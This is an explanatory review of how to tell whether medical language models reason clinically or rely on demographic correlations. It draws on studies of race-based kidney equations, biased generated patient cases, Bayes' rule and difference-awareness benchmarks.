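# Distinguishing clinical reasoning from demographic correlation in language model outputs

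## Why is it hard to tell medical reasoning from demographic correlation?

Doctors, patients and hospitals use large language models to suggest diagnoses, summarise records and answer questions about treatment. The patient descriptions given to these models usually include demographic attributes such as age, sex, race, ethnicity, income or housing status. Some of these attributes are medically relevant, but they may also affect a model's answer only because certain groups often appeared alongside certain diseases or treatments in its training text. Medical reasoning and demographic correlation can both lead to a correct diagnosis, so the diagnosis alone does not show which one produced it.

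### What a model picks up from its training text

Developers train a language model mainly by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout an enormous collection of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did come next more probable. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) describes the result as an imprint of the text's vocabulary that researchers can measure in the model's answers. Training strengthens any pattern that helps predict the next token, without distinguishing true sentences from false ones or facts of physiology from prescribing habits.

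Developers then refine the model by training it on examples of good answers and using people's rankings of competing answers to reward the kind people prefer. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, explains both methods. Both start from whatever associations the model learned in the first stage.

Models also learn medical knowledge this way, from a mix of sources. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, traced the sources of clinical abbreviations in large open training collections. Research publications were the largest source, but they supplied less than half of the documents for the typical abbreviation. The rest came from health companies' websites, medical dictionaries, news articles, patient forums and personal blogs. The more often an abbreviation appeared with its meaning, the more reliably models could expand it (rank correlations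 between 0.56 and 0.72). Models also picked up falsehoods, and their tendency to repeat a false claim was more closely related to the share of documents supporting it than to the number of such documents. Two of the false claims were that fluoride causes cancer and that magnet therapy treats arthritis. In one collection, among documents that either supported or denied each claim, 61% supported the fluoride claim and 66% supported the magnet therapy claim. None of the three models that the team checked against their own training text denied either claim.

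The text that models learn from also includes statements about groups of people. Some are medically sound, such as that women are much more likely than men to have lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Others record unequal treatment by doctors. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) lists studies in which Black patients received less adequate pain relief than White patients, and one in which opioid prescriptions were more common among White, middle-aged, married patients. A model that learns what doctors usually prescribe to each kind of patient learns these disparities along with the pharmacology.

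Doctors' notes also describe patients differently by race. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) searched 13 million notes from one American health system for words that cast doubt on the patient, such as "claims", "insists" or "poor historian". Fewer than 1% of notes contained any, but the odds of finding one were 1.29 times as high in notes on Black patients as in notes on White patients, after adjustment for insurance, diagnoses of addiction and mental illness, and the type of clinician and department. General-purpose models train mostly on web text and on few hospital notes. Some specialised medical models do train on these notes, and any model used inside a hospital has to process them.

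Training text also misrepresents the demographics of the population. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, counted how often 18 diseases appeared near words for race or gender in a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. Only about 8% of disease mentions had a racial term within the surrounding 100 words. When one appeared, it was a term used for Black people 46% of the time, although they make up about 12% of the US population. Part of that excess may come from "black" used as a colour, and part from writers who mention race only when the patient is not White.

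Models don't seem to simply reproduce these counts, so inspecting the training text may not reveal their shortcuts. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) examined models trained on a single known collection of text. For each of 89 diseases, it compared the racial group that each model linked most strongly to the disease with the group mentioned most often beside it in the text. Agreement was generally poor. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) examined a 2019 model trained on hospital notes and found 32 significant differences between groups in its word predictions, 21 of which ran against the word frequencies in the notes. For instance, "refused" was about twice as frequent in notes on Black patients as in notes on White patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a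 White man. The comparison is rough because Soetan sorted the notes by the race in the admission record, which the text of a note may never mention.

The training text does matter, though. Maslenkova and colleagues trained nine small models, one for each combination of three designs and three text collections, and gave them cases of patients in pain. Adding the patient's ethnicity changed the probability of pain medicines in every model. Models trained on medical literature tended towards more medication for Black patients than for patients of unstated ethnicity, while models trained on general web text tended towards less. These models had under 200 million parameters, far fewer than current systems, so the pattern may not carry over. Still, the direction of a demographic effect can depend on the choice of training text. Researchers can't determine that direction from word counts in the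 text, so they have to test the model itself.

### Two working definitions

A test needs a definition of clinical reasoning that an observer can check, and medicine doesn't offer a ready-made one. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) treats the lack of an agreed definition as an established finding in medical education. Its working definition describes a process of combining and updating information from different times and sources to form, revise and justify a picture of the patient's problem, and to reach defensible decisions about tests and treatment.

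Researchers can't directly observe whether a model reasons like a good doctor, but they can observe how its answer changes when the case changes. Here, a model *reasons clinically* if its answer changes with the medically relevant facts, in the right direction and in the same way across patients. For example, a blood test result that makes a disease more likely should raise the model's estimate of that disease as much for a rich patient as for a poor one, unless there is a medical reason for the difference.

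A model uses a *demographic shortcut* if it substitutes a demographic attribute for medical evidence because the two appeared together in the training text. The sign is an answer that changes with the group label when the label adds no medical information. That last condition matters most. A patient's sex is informative to a doctor who suspects lupus and has no test results yet, because the disease is more common in women, and Bayes' rule gives how much it should change the estimated probability. Sex adds very little once highly specific test results are in. The same attribute can therefore be evidence in one case and a shortcut in another, and a model may well use demographic attributes in both ways within one answer.

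These definitions concern behaviour and leave open whether a language model "really" reasons, which is partly a dispute about what the word means. A model could satisfy the first definition through an internal process that no doctor would recognise, and this would not make patients worse off.

### One case, two routes to the same answer

Most tests of medical models use clinical vignettes, which are short patient cases like those in licensing exams. In one invented example, a 28-year-old Black woman has had painful, swollen finger joints for two months. She has a rash across both cheeks that worsens in the sun, protein in her urine, and a positive blood test for antibodies against double-stranded DNA. The model has to give the most likely diagnosis.

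A model can reach a correct diagnosis through medical reasoning or demographic correlation, so the correct answer alone doesn't show which it used. Suppose a test question describes a 28-year-old Black woman with joint pain, a rash, kidney problems and an antibody that is fairly specific to lupus. One model might diagnose lupus from the antibody and the symptoms that fit it. Another might give the same diagnosis because "28-year-old Black woman" and "joint pain" often precede the word "lupus" in medical writing.

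The two models give different answers for other patients. If a 60-year-old White man has the same findings, the first model should still answer lupus, but the second may not. If another young Black woman has sore joints and a rash, but teaches at a primary school where a viral infection is spreading and has a blood test confirming that infection, the second model is likely to answer lupus incorrectly. An exam with only one version of each case would reveal this difference only by luck. If exam writers choose typical patients for each disease, which makes sense for teaching, a model can even gain marks by relying on demographics.

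A high score is weak evidence about how a model reached its answers. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested four open models on 1,552 questions from the Spanish exam for specialist training. The three larger ones would have ranked among roughly the first 600 to 3,000 candidates. Yet in 13–38% of their correct answers, the models rejected one of the wrong options for a clinically unsound reason. Some questions came with images, and accuracy did not change when the researchers removed or replaced them, so the models were not getting those answers from the images.

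Newer and broader tests also find that models can know medicine without reasoning well about a case. The ten models in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scored near the maximum on knowledge of guidelines but averaged 0.543 out of 1 on clinical reasoning. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models had to request information about a patient one item at a time. They averaged 66.6% on the diagnosis and 43.6% on weighing it against the alternatives, which was the weakest part for every model. None of these studies varied the patient's demographics, so they are not evidence of demographic shortcuts. They do show that a model can reach a correct answer without reasoning well, so a correct answer does not rule out such a shortcut.

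*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It scored ten models' diagnoses and written justifications against the judgement of an expert panel. Across 3,033 case-model pairs, the diagnosis and justification scores never differed by 3 points or more, and the paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern matching. That conclusion seems too strong, because I would expect the two scores to be closely linked even if the models were pattern matching.

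The conclusion seems too strong. A model that reached "lupus" from the patient's age and race could still list the rash and the antibodies afterwards, because they are in the case and a justification of lupus normally includes them.

### A shortcut in patient notes

Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, found a shortcut in a task where the right answer is less open to dispute. They gave language models the "social history" part of hospital notes, where clinicians record a patient's drinking, smoking, drug use and living conditions. The model had to find any mention of drugs and then classify the patient's use as current, past, or absent/unknown. Because the task was to report what the note documents, a mention of alcohol alone didn't count as evidence of drug use, even though drinkers may well be more likely than other people to use drugs.

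The team measured the false positive rate, which is the share of notes with no documented drug use in which the model reported drug use. For Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, given no examples, the rate was 66.21% when the patient drank and 28.83% when the note recorded no drinking or left it unknown. The split was nearly the same for smoking, at 61.11% against 29.76%.

This gap alone doesn't prove that the word "alcohol" misled the model, because notes on drinkers may also be longer, mention more substances, or use vaguer language. So the researchers deleted the mentions of alcohol and ran the same notes again. The error rate fell from 66.21% to 55.17%, which means that the mentions caused some, but not all, of the errors. The rate in the comparison notes also fell slightly, to 25.23%, so about four fifths of the original gap remained. Mentions of smoking, which often remained in the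 text, may account for part of it.

Prompting helped more than deletion. Three worked examples lowered the rate for drinkers to 48.28%, and examples with an instruction to reason step by step lowered it to 33.79%.

The error rates also differed between men and women. Among patients who drank, the model wrongly reported drug use for 71.15% of men and 53.66% of women. Among those without recorded drinking, the rates were almost equal, at 28.42% and 29.13%. Sakib and colleagues interpret this as a second shortcut, based on the patient's sex, that compounds the first. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than for alcohol. They compared men's notes with women's notes and did not change the sex within a note (a demographic swap), so differences in what clinicians write about men and women could produce the same result. The samples of drinkers are also small, since the percentages correspond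 to about 74 of 104 men and 22 of 41 women. In another model, Qwen-72B, the gap was reversed, with more false reports for women.

Errors of this kind can harm patients. A false report of drug use, for example, can stay in a patient's medical record and affect how the next doctor responds to a request for pain relief. Demographic shortcuts are riskiest for patients who are unlike the rest of their group. Suppose that nine in ten patients with a disease are women, and that a model recognises the disease only in women. Its average score will look respectable because it is right about most patients, but it will miss every man with the disease. A doctor with the same blind spot would miss the men in only one practice, where a colleague might catch them, whereas the model would repeat the mistake in every hospital that runs it.

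## When should a patient's demographics change the medical answer?

A demographic attribute should change a medical answer only if it gives information about the patient that the rest of the case does not. That depends on why the attribute and the disease occur together. The four common explanations call for different responses from a doctor or a model.

### Four explanations for a link between a group and a disease

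Some links between demographics and disease are directly biological. Only people with a prostate can get prostate cancer. A doctor who sees a 30-year-old woman with sudden pain low in the abdomen has to consider a pregnancy outside the womb, which can kill her. A model that listed the same possible diagnoses for a man of that age with the same pain would usually be wrong. These differences depend on the patient's organs, and the sex in the record is a good but imperfect guide to them. For example, some transgender men can become pregnant.

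Other attributes make a disease more or less common without being necessary for it. Most people with lupus are women, but men get it too. The *base rate* of a disease in a group is how common the disease is in that group. It should affect a doctor's starting estimate of how likely a patient is to have the disease, but it can't settle the diagnosis by itself.

A group label can also stand in for something nobody has measured, such as ancestry or exposure to a harmful substance. Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, is more common in people whose ancestors lived in regions with malaria. Race is a rough guide to ancestry, and in some countries a poor one. *Critical analysis of the estimated glomerular filtration rate*, a review of kidney function tests, points out that most Brazilians have both European and African ancestry, whatever race they report. A doctor who suspects sickle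 cell disease can order a blood test that detects it directly, and then no longer needs the patient's race to make the diagnosis.

It is often hard to tell what a demographic label stands for. To test lung function, doctors measure how much air a patient can blow out in one second and compare it with the volume expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Black Americans have lower volumes on average than White Americans. Part of the gap may come from body build and part from polluted air, dangerous jobs and other harmful exposures. If exposures are the cause, setting a lower expected volume for Black patients makes damaged lungs look normal.

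Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, express the question as a single number:

φ = (average exposure damage in the group − average exposure damage in the reference group) ÷ (observed gap in lung function)

A φ of 1 means that exposures explain the whole gap, and a φ of 0 means that they explain none of it. Medical societies now recommend an equation that averages over four racial groups and does not use the patient's race. Using a US health survey of 9,878 adults, Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that this equation implies a φ of about 0.62 for Black adults. That figure is an implicit assumption, not a measurement of the damage from exposures, so even without race the equation still depends on an assumption about what race had stood for.

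The right adjustment can also depend on the decision being made. A 1978 US rule on cotton dust required adjusting lung readings for race, to stop employers from rejecting Black applicants because Black people's readings were lower on average. In a clinic, the same adjustment can delay a sick patient's diagnosis.

Finally, a link can come from unequal care. A well-known example involves a statistical algorithm, not a language model, that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

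The algorithm did not use race. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list its inputs as insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. The bias came from using predicted healthcare costs as a substitute for future illness. Health systems spend less on Black patients because they have less access to care, so the algorithm could predict costs accurately while misjudging need. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for the programme, so the error directly affected who got help. Correcting it would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

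NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that the study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, so Black patients were about 12% of the sample. They already had more than 12% of the places, but they should have had far more because they were sicker. Comparing their share of the places with their share of the sample would therefore have missed the problem. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that changing what the algorithm predicted reduced the bias by 84%.

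Language models' training text includes records of doctors giving Black patients less pain relief than other patients. These records reflect what doctors did, not what patients needed. They are no reason to give a Black patient less pain relief, but they may be a reason to check whether earlier doctors undertreated that patient's pain.

### How much a base rate should matter

For base rates, probability theory gives the exact size of the justified effect. Let D stand for having the disease and E for a finding, such as a positive blood test. Bayes' rule gives the probability of disease once the doctor has seen the finding:

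P(D | E) = P(D) × P(E | D) ÷ P(E)

The same rule gives the probability that the patient does not have the disease:

P(not D | E) = P(not D) × P(E | not D) ÷ P(E)

Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E), which is usually hard to know:

P(D | E) ÷ P(not D | E) = [P(D) ÷ P(not D)] × [P(E | D) ÷ P(E | not D)]

The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a finding is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. In words, then:

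posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a disease affects 2% of one group and 1% of another, and a patient from each group has a positive test result with a likelihood ratio of 50. The patient from the 2% group has prior odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by 50 gives posterior odds of 1.02, and so a probability of 1.02 ÷ 2.02, or about 50.5%. The other patient has prior odds of 0.01 ÷ 0.99, posterior odds of 0.505 and a probability of about 33.6%. If the findings are much stronger, with a likelihood ratio of 5,000, the probabilities are 99.0% and 98.1%.

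| Likelihood ratio of the findings | 2% base rate | 1% base rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no useful findings yet) | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1 point |
| 50 | 50.5% | 33.6% | about 17 points |
| 5,000 | 99.0% | 98.1% | about 1 point |

As evidence for the disease gets stronger, the justified difference between the two patients therefore grows at first, peaks at about 17 points when the likelihood ratio is near 70, and then shrinks as the evidence becomes conclusive. Strong evidence against the disease also shrinks the difference, and a likelihood ratio of 0.1 leaves the patients at about 0.2% and 0.1%. A model that gives these patients 50% and 34% after a moderately informative test may be reasoning correctly, but a 17-point difference after a nearly conclusive test would be an error. Whether either difference should affect treatment also depends on the decision threshold, the probability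 above which a doctor would act.

Even when a model handles base rates perfectly, the size of the demographic effect depends on whether a researcher compares odds or probabilities. In every row of the table, the odds for the patient from the 2% group are about 2.02 times the odds for the other patient, so the effect looks constant when measured in odds. The same effect nearly vanishes when measured in probabilities.

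The calculation assumes that a finding is equally strong evidence in both groups, which may not be true. Suppose that the finding is a rash, that the 2% group has darker skin, and that doctors miss half of the real rashes in that group but their false positive rate stays the same. The likelihood ratio for that group is then 25 instead of 50, and the patient's probability falls to 33.8%, almost the same as for the patient from the 1% group. Combining findings requires a related assumption. A doctor can multiply a ratio of 50 by a ratio of 100 to get 5,000 only if the two findings are independent both among people with the disease and among people without it. A rash and a complaint that sunlight causes rashes are probably not independent in this way.

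The difference can also disappear if the doctor learns the factor that caused it. Suppose that working with a certain chemical raises the risk of the disease from 0.5% to 5.5% in both groups, and that 30% of one group and 10% of the other have worked with it. Those numbers produce the base rates of 2% and 1%. Once the doctor knows whether the patient has worked with the chemical, the risk is 5.5% or 0.5% regardless of group. If the chemical explained only part of the difference between the groups, knowing the patient's group would still help the doctor estimate the risk.

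### Correct logic with the wrong numbers

A model can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still be wrong, because the rule does not supply its inputs. If the model had learned a base rate of 10% for a group whose true rate is 2%, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise its estimate to 84.7% instead of 50.5%. Its estimates would still rise and fall with the evidence as they should, so someone who checked only for consistency would not find the error.

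Medicine made a mistake of this kind for about two decades when estimating how well the kidneys filter blood. Doctors can't easily measure the filtration rate, so they estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product from muscle. A high level suggests that the kidneys are not removing enough of it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* recounts the history. The first widely used equation, published in 1999, had six inputs, including whether the patient was African American. Its developers justified including race on the grounds that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Later versions in 2000, 2006, 2009 and 2012 kept race while changing the other inputs and the weights.

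The race term implied that the same finding means something different in two groups. That would have justified treating the groups differently if it were true and no better measure of muscle existed. *A Single-Center Assessment* calls this claim an unsupported misconception. Even a real average difference in muscle would have been a weak basis for adjusting an individual's result, since a doctor can see whether a patient is muscular or frail.

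The 2009 equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. A result of 55 became about 64, above the usual cut-off of 60 for reduced kidney function. Overestimating kidney function can delay diagnosis, treatment and consideration for a transplant. In 2021 a consensus statement recommended equations without race, according to *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* (Mensah, 2026). *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism* reports that the hospital group Mass General Brigham reclassified one in three of its Black patients after it adopted a race-neutral calculation.

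The old rule is still in the textbooks, papers and websites that language models learn from. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested four chatbots (ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude) on nine questions, each asked five times. Two doctors checked every answer for discredited claims about race and found some from all four chatbots. When asked how to calculate kidney function, both OpenAI models sometimes recommended using race, even when the question did not mention it, and some answers defended this with the claim about muscle mass.

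All the chatbots gave false information about racial differences in skin thickness, but all correctly rejected the idea that White people have larger brains than Black people. GPT-4 was right about pain thresholds every time, while Claude sometimes described a biological difference that does not exist. Omiye and colleagues suggest that later training on human ratings may have corrected the most notorious falsehoods but not the technical ones.

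The problem answers about lung capacity appeared only when the question specified a Black man or woman. One GPT-4 answer put "normal" values for Black people 10–15% below those for White people. Surveys do find a lower average among Black people, but it is a mistake to call that average normal, because part of the gap may be due to lung damage.

The study's questions covered formulas and facts, so they could not show whether a model would apply the old rule to a patient. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, using 20,000 simulated patients who varied in age, sex, creatinine level and race. They asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function, then fitted an equation of the same form as the medical one to each model's answers. The equation's multiplier for Black patients would be 1 if race made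 no difference. It was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

GPT-4 came very close to reproducing the 2009 multiplier of 1.159, although no one had asked it to use an equation. Han and colleagues suggest that Claude's higher figure may reflect a stronger racial bias. Claude may instead have learned the 2006 formula, which used a multiplier of 1.212. Gemini's result shows that a model can largely avoid the error. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures are not a guide to current systems, but the same method would work on current systems too.

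### Who decides what is relevant?

Most demographic questions have no agreed equation, and where one exists, experts may disagree about including race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from the calculators for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies had refused to remove it from calculators that estimate the risks of chest surgery and of fractures from osteoporosis. These societies found that removing race reduced accuracy disproportionately, and they considered this unfair to underserved patients. Mensah adds that, outside North America, researchers have barely tested whether removing race changes the assessment of a patient's cardiovascular risk. A model that uses race to estimate fracture risk but not kidney function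 may be following current guidance.

Where no guideline exists, researchers usually ask clinicians. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 84 paired questions about patients with serious or terminal illness. The two questions in a pair differ only in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis. One pair asks whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain, who is 30 years old in one version and 90 in the other. Three palliative care doctors read GPT-4o's answers from July 2024 and judged, among other things, whether the ideal answers to the two questions should differ.

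In 91% of their ratings, the doctors thought that the answers should be the same, and they were unanimous about this for 67 of the 84 pairs. Agreement corrected for chance was still poor (0.15 and 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), because "the same" was by far the most common rating. If three doctors had each chosen it at random for 91% of the pairs, they would have all chosen it for about 63 of the 84. So the doctors agreed that exceptions are rare, but hardly agreed on which pairs were exceptions. The dataset also counts diagnosis as part of a patient's identity. A doctor may have good reasons to treat a patient with cancer differently from one with liver failure, so the 91% is not purely a judgement about demographics.

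The doctors also disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answers were biased. They found bias in 26% of individual ratings. A majority of the doctors found bias in 15% of pairs, and at least one doctor found it in 57%. In one pair, GPT-4o recommended opioids for both a White and a Hispanic patient who were dying in pain. For the White patient, it explained how to choose and adjust the dose. For the Hispanic patient, it left most of this out and advised the doctor to consider cultural factors and possible fears of addiction. All three doctors called this biased, but a test that compared only whether GPT-4o recommended opioids would have missed it.

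The dataset also includes 100 direct questions, many of which contain a prejudiced assumption. An example is whether Black patients need fewer opioids because they tolerate pain better. The doctors reported bias in 33% of their ratings of the answers. The most common fault was failing to challenge the assumption, which could happen even when the final advice was good.

It is often better to check a model's answers against data from real patients than to decide in advance whether an attribute is relevant. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026) had five language models fill in a questionnaire about abortion stigma on behalf of 627 invented women. Four of the five models scored Black women higher than White women on worry about other people's judgement. In the survey of real patients used for comparison, Black women had reported less worry than White women. The researchers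 then asked five reproductive-health experts to interpret the models' answers.

The experts wanted models to consider demographics, but as a reason to ask questions rather than to draw conclusions. They said a patient's age or reproductive history can help a clinician decide what to ask next. One said that several previous abortions can be a sign of a violent partner, and that the right response is to ask about the relationship. They were more cautious about race, because a racial label covers people with very different histories, including recent immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean. One warned that a counsellor who assumes a patient fears judgement, and presses the point, could make her feel that she ought to fear it.

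This advice fits the chemical example above. Asking about the patient's work, relationships or symptoms can provide a fact about the individual to use instead of a fact about the group. But an unconscious patient can't answer, and many uses of language models involve a fixed record and a single reply. The panel was also small, with five experts on one subject. Still, if a test requires a diagnosis, a model can't get credit for asking a question, even when that would be the best response.

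### Ignoring differences that matter

A model can also err by treating groups the same when it shouldn't. If it gave a man and a woman the same probability of lupus before seeing any specific test results, it would be ignoring the fact that lupus is more common in women. Most fairness tests would count this as a success. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* and found that 32 rewarded equal treatment of groups. They call the ability to recognise meaningful differences between groups *difference awareness*.

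To measure it, they wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. Four benchmarks are about facts, such as when US law permits an employer to consider religion. For example, a synagogue may restrict its search for a new director to Jewish candidates. The other four depend on values that the researchers state openly, for example in judging whether it is worse for one group than another to wear a particular costume.

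The benchmarks produce two scores. DiffAware is the share of questions needing a distinction on which the model picks the right group. CtxtAware shows whether the model makes distinctions only where it should:

CtxtAware = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions)

An unwarranted distinction is an answer that singles out a group when equal treatment was right. Both scores are 1 for a perfect model and about one third for one that guesses. The second score is needed because a model could raise the first by making distinctions everywhere.

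Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9B, scored nearly perfectly on popular fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but did no better on DiffAware. Instructions to be unbiased usually made DiffAware worse. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised DiffAware and lowered CtxtAware.

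None of this is direct evidence about medicine. Wang and colleagues say that their benchmarks leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently. But the findings do suggest that training or instructing a medical model to avoid bias could make it discard a base rate that a good doctor would use.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models have this ability but often fail to use it. The questions require judging both whether a difference between the groups is relevant and what follows from it. They hypothesise that models replace this difficult task with the simpler one of treating everyone the same. Psychologists have described similar substitutions in people.

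Their remedy is to have the model first decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then answer the question with that decision in the prompt. They tested this on ten models, including some from 2026, with the four value-based benchmarks, and it gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations. They also examined the activations (the numbers a model computes internally) of seven open models. In six of them, when the model answered normally, the units associated with equal treatment were usually more active than those associated with different treatment.

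The results show that prompting can get models to make more distinctions, but it is less clear whether the models can judge when a distinction is right. Different treatment is right for half of the questions in each benchmark, so a model with good judgement would choose it about half of the time in the first step. Llama-3-8B chose it for at least 98.9% of the questions in every benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna chose it for 97% of questions about affirmative action and 11% of those about cultural appropriation. A model that nearly always chooses different treatment can improve its DiffAware score without any judgement, because that score leaves out the questions where equal treatment is right.

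Zhang and colleagues describe this problem as the shortcut moving from the second step to the first. They also replaced the models' first-step decisions with the correct ones, and then with the opposite ones. On two of the four benchmarks this hardly changed the final scores, and in some cases the wrong decisions led to equal or better results. The substitution theory may still be right about why models default to equal treatment. But a medical model would need to know which differences matter for the patient's condition, and the team deliberately left out the fact-based benchmarks closest to that task.

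## Do models' links between groups and diseases match real disease rates?

A model can use base rates correctly only if the rates it has learned are roughly right. Researchers can check those rates by having the model write many short cases about patients with a given disease and counting how many of the patients belong to each group. They then compare the counts with epidemiological data on who actually gets the disease.

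### A thousand invented patients per disease

*Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) established the design for these tests. It covered 18 conditions: some about equally common in all groups, such as COVID-19; some with a known biological link to a group, such as multiple sclerosis; and some with a real or perceived link to geography or poverty, such as tuberculosis. The researchers used ten differently worded prompts to ask GPT-4 for a short case that included the patient's demographics. For each condition, they ran every prompt 100 times, producing 1,000 patients. They took the real US figures for comparison from published studies and national statistics.

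When GPT-4 wrote 1,000 cases of sarcoidosis, a disease in which clumps of inflamed tissue form in the lungs and other organs, it made the patient Black in 966, female in 835, and a Black woman in 810. Sarcoidosis is more common in Black people and in women, but not by nearly enough to produce those numbers. Rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis are also more common in women, and women made up 97% and 96% of the patients whose gender GPT-4 stated. Hispanic and Asian patients were generally too rare, except in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where they were too common. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women at similar rates, GPT-4 wrote mostly about men.

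The team also tried two corrective instructions. Telling GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group barely changed the counts. When told to avoid bias, it produced more women and more Black patients than the real figures warranted for every disease. If the counts simply reflected rates stored in the model, the second instruction should not have changed them so much.

### Reasoning models did no better

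OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, write out their reasoning before they answer. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test on them with the same 18 conditions and 1,000 patients per condition, for a total of 36,000 cases. They defined misrepresentation as a simple difference:

misrepresentation = group's share of the model's patients − group's share of real US patients

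If 60% of a model's HIV patients were Black and the real figure were 40%, misrepresentation would be +20 percentage points. The team treated anything beyond 20 points in either direction as significant. These were the medians across the 18 conditions:

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 points | +31 points |
| White | −8.2 points | −21 points |
| Hispanic | −14 points | −8.8 points |
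| Asian | −4.6 points | −4.4 points |

The errors varied widely around the medians. For Black patients, they ranged from −12 to +75 points for o3-mini and from −21 to +81 for DeepSeek-R1. o3-mini was off by more than 20 points for at least one racial group in 14 of the 18 conditions, and DeepSeek-R1 in 16. GPT-4 was off by that much in 12 conditions in the original study, where its median error for Black patients was +15 points. The comparison is approximate because Docking and colleagues did not rerun GPT-4 alongside the newer models. But their prompts specified a US population, which should have brought the newer models closer to the US figures.

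Docking and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for a random sample of 20 cases. When choosing the patient's demographics, the model wrote that the disease was "more prevalent in" some group but did not cite any rates. They suggest that deliberating about demographics in this way may strengthen the stereotype. That is plausible, but it rests on 20 cases from one model, and written reasoning may not reveal what determined the choice.

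The problem extends beyond American data. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models against Chinese national statistics. In one model's high blood pressure cases, 79.2% of the patients were men, when the real figure was 42.4%.

### The share of patients is not the risk of disease

These tests measure P(group | disease), the share of people with a disease who belong to a group. A doctor who is assessing a patient needs the base rate of the disease in the patient's group, P(disease | group). Bayes' rule connects the two:

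P(group | disease) = P(disease | group) × P(group) ÷ P(disease)

The size of the group therefore matters as well as its risk. For sarcoidosis, Hena (2020), in *Sarcoidosis Epidemiology*, gives US rates of 141.4 per 100,000 for Black people and 49.8 for White people. *Epidemiology, Pathogenesis, and Diagnosis of Cardiac Sarcoidosis* adds figures from the same database for Hispanic and Asian people. Multiplying each rate by the group's rounded share of the US population in the 2020 census gives its approximate share of patients:

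| Group | Share of population | Cases per 100,000 members | Share of patients in these four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58% | 49.8 | 57% |
| Black | 12% | 141.4 | 33% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 21.7 | 8% |
| Asian | 6% | 18.9 | 2% |

Black Americans are nearly three times as likely as White Americans to have sarcoidosis, yet most patients are White. Each group's share of patients would also differ in another country, even if its risk were the same. When Zack and colleagues mentioned Norway in the prompt, GPT-4 generated more White patients for most diseases, as would a model that matched real disease rates perfectly.

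The equation can also be used in reverse to find the relative risk that GPT-4's counts would imply. If all 34 sarcoidosis patients not identified as Black were White, there would be about 28 Black patients for every White patient. Since the population has nearly five White people for every Black person, a Black person would have to be about 137 times as likely as a White person to have the disease, compared with a real ratio of 2.8.

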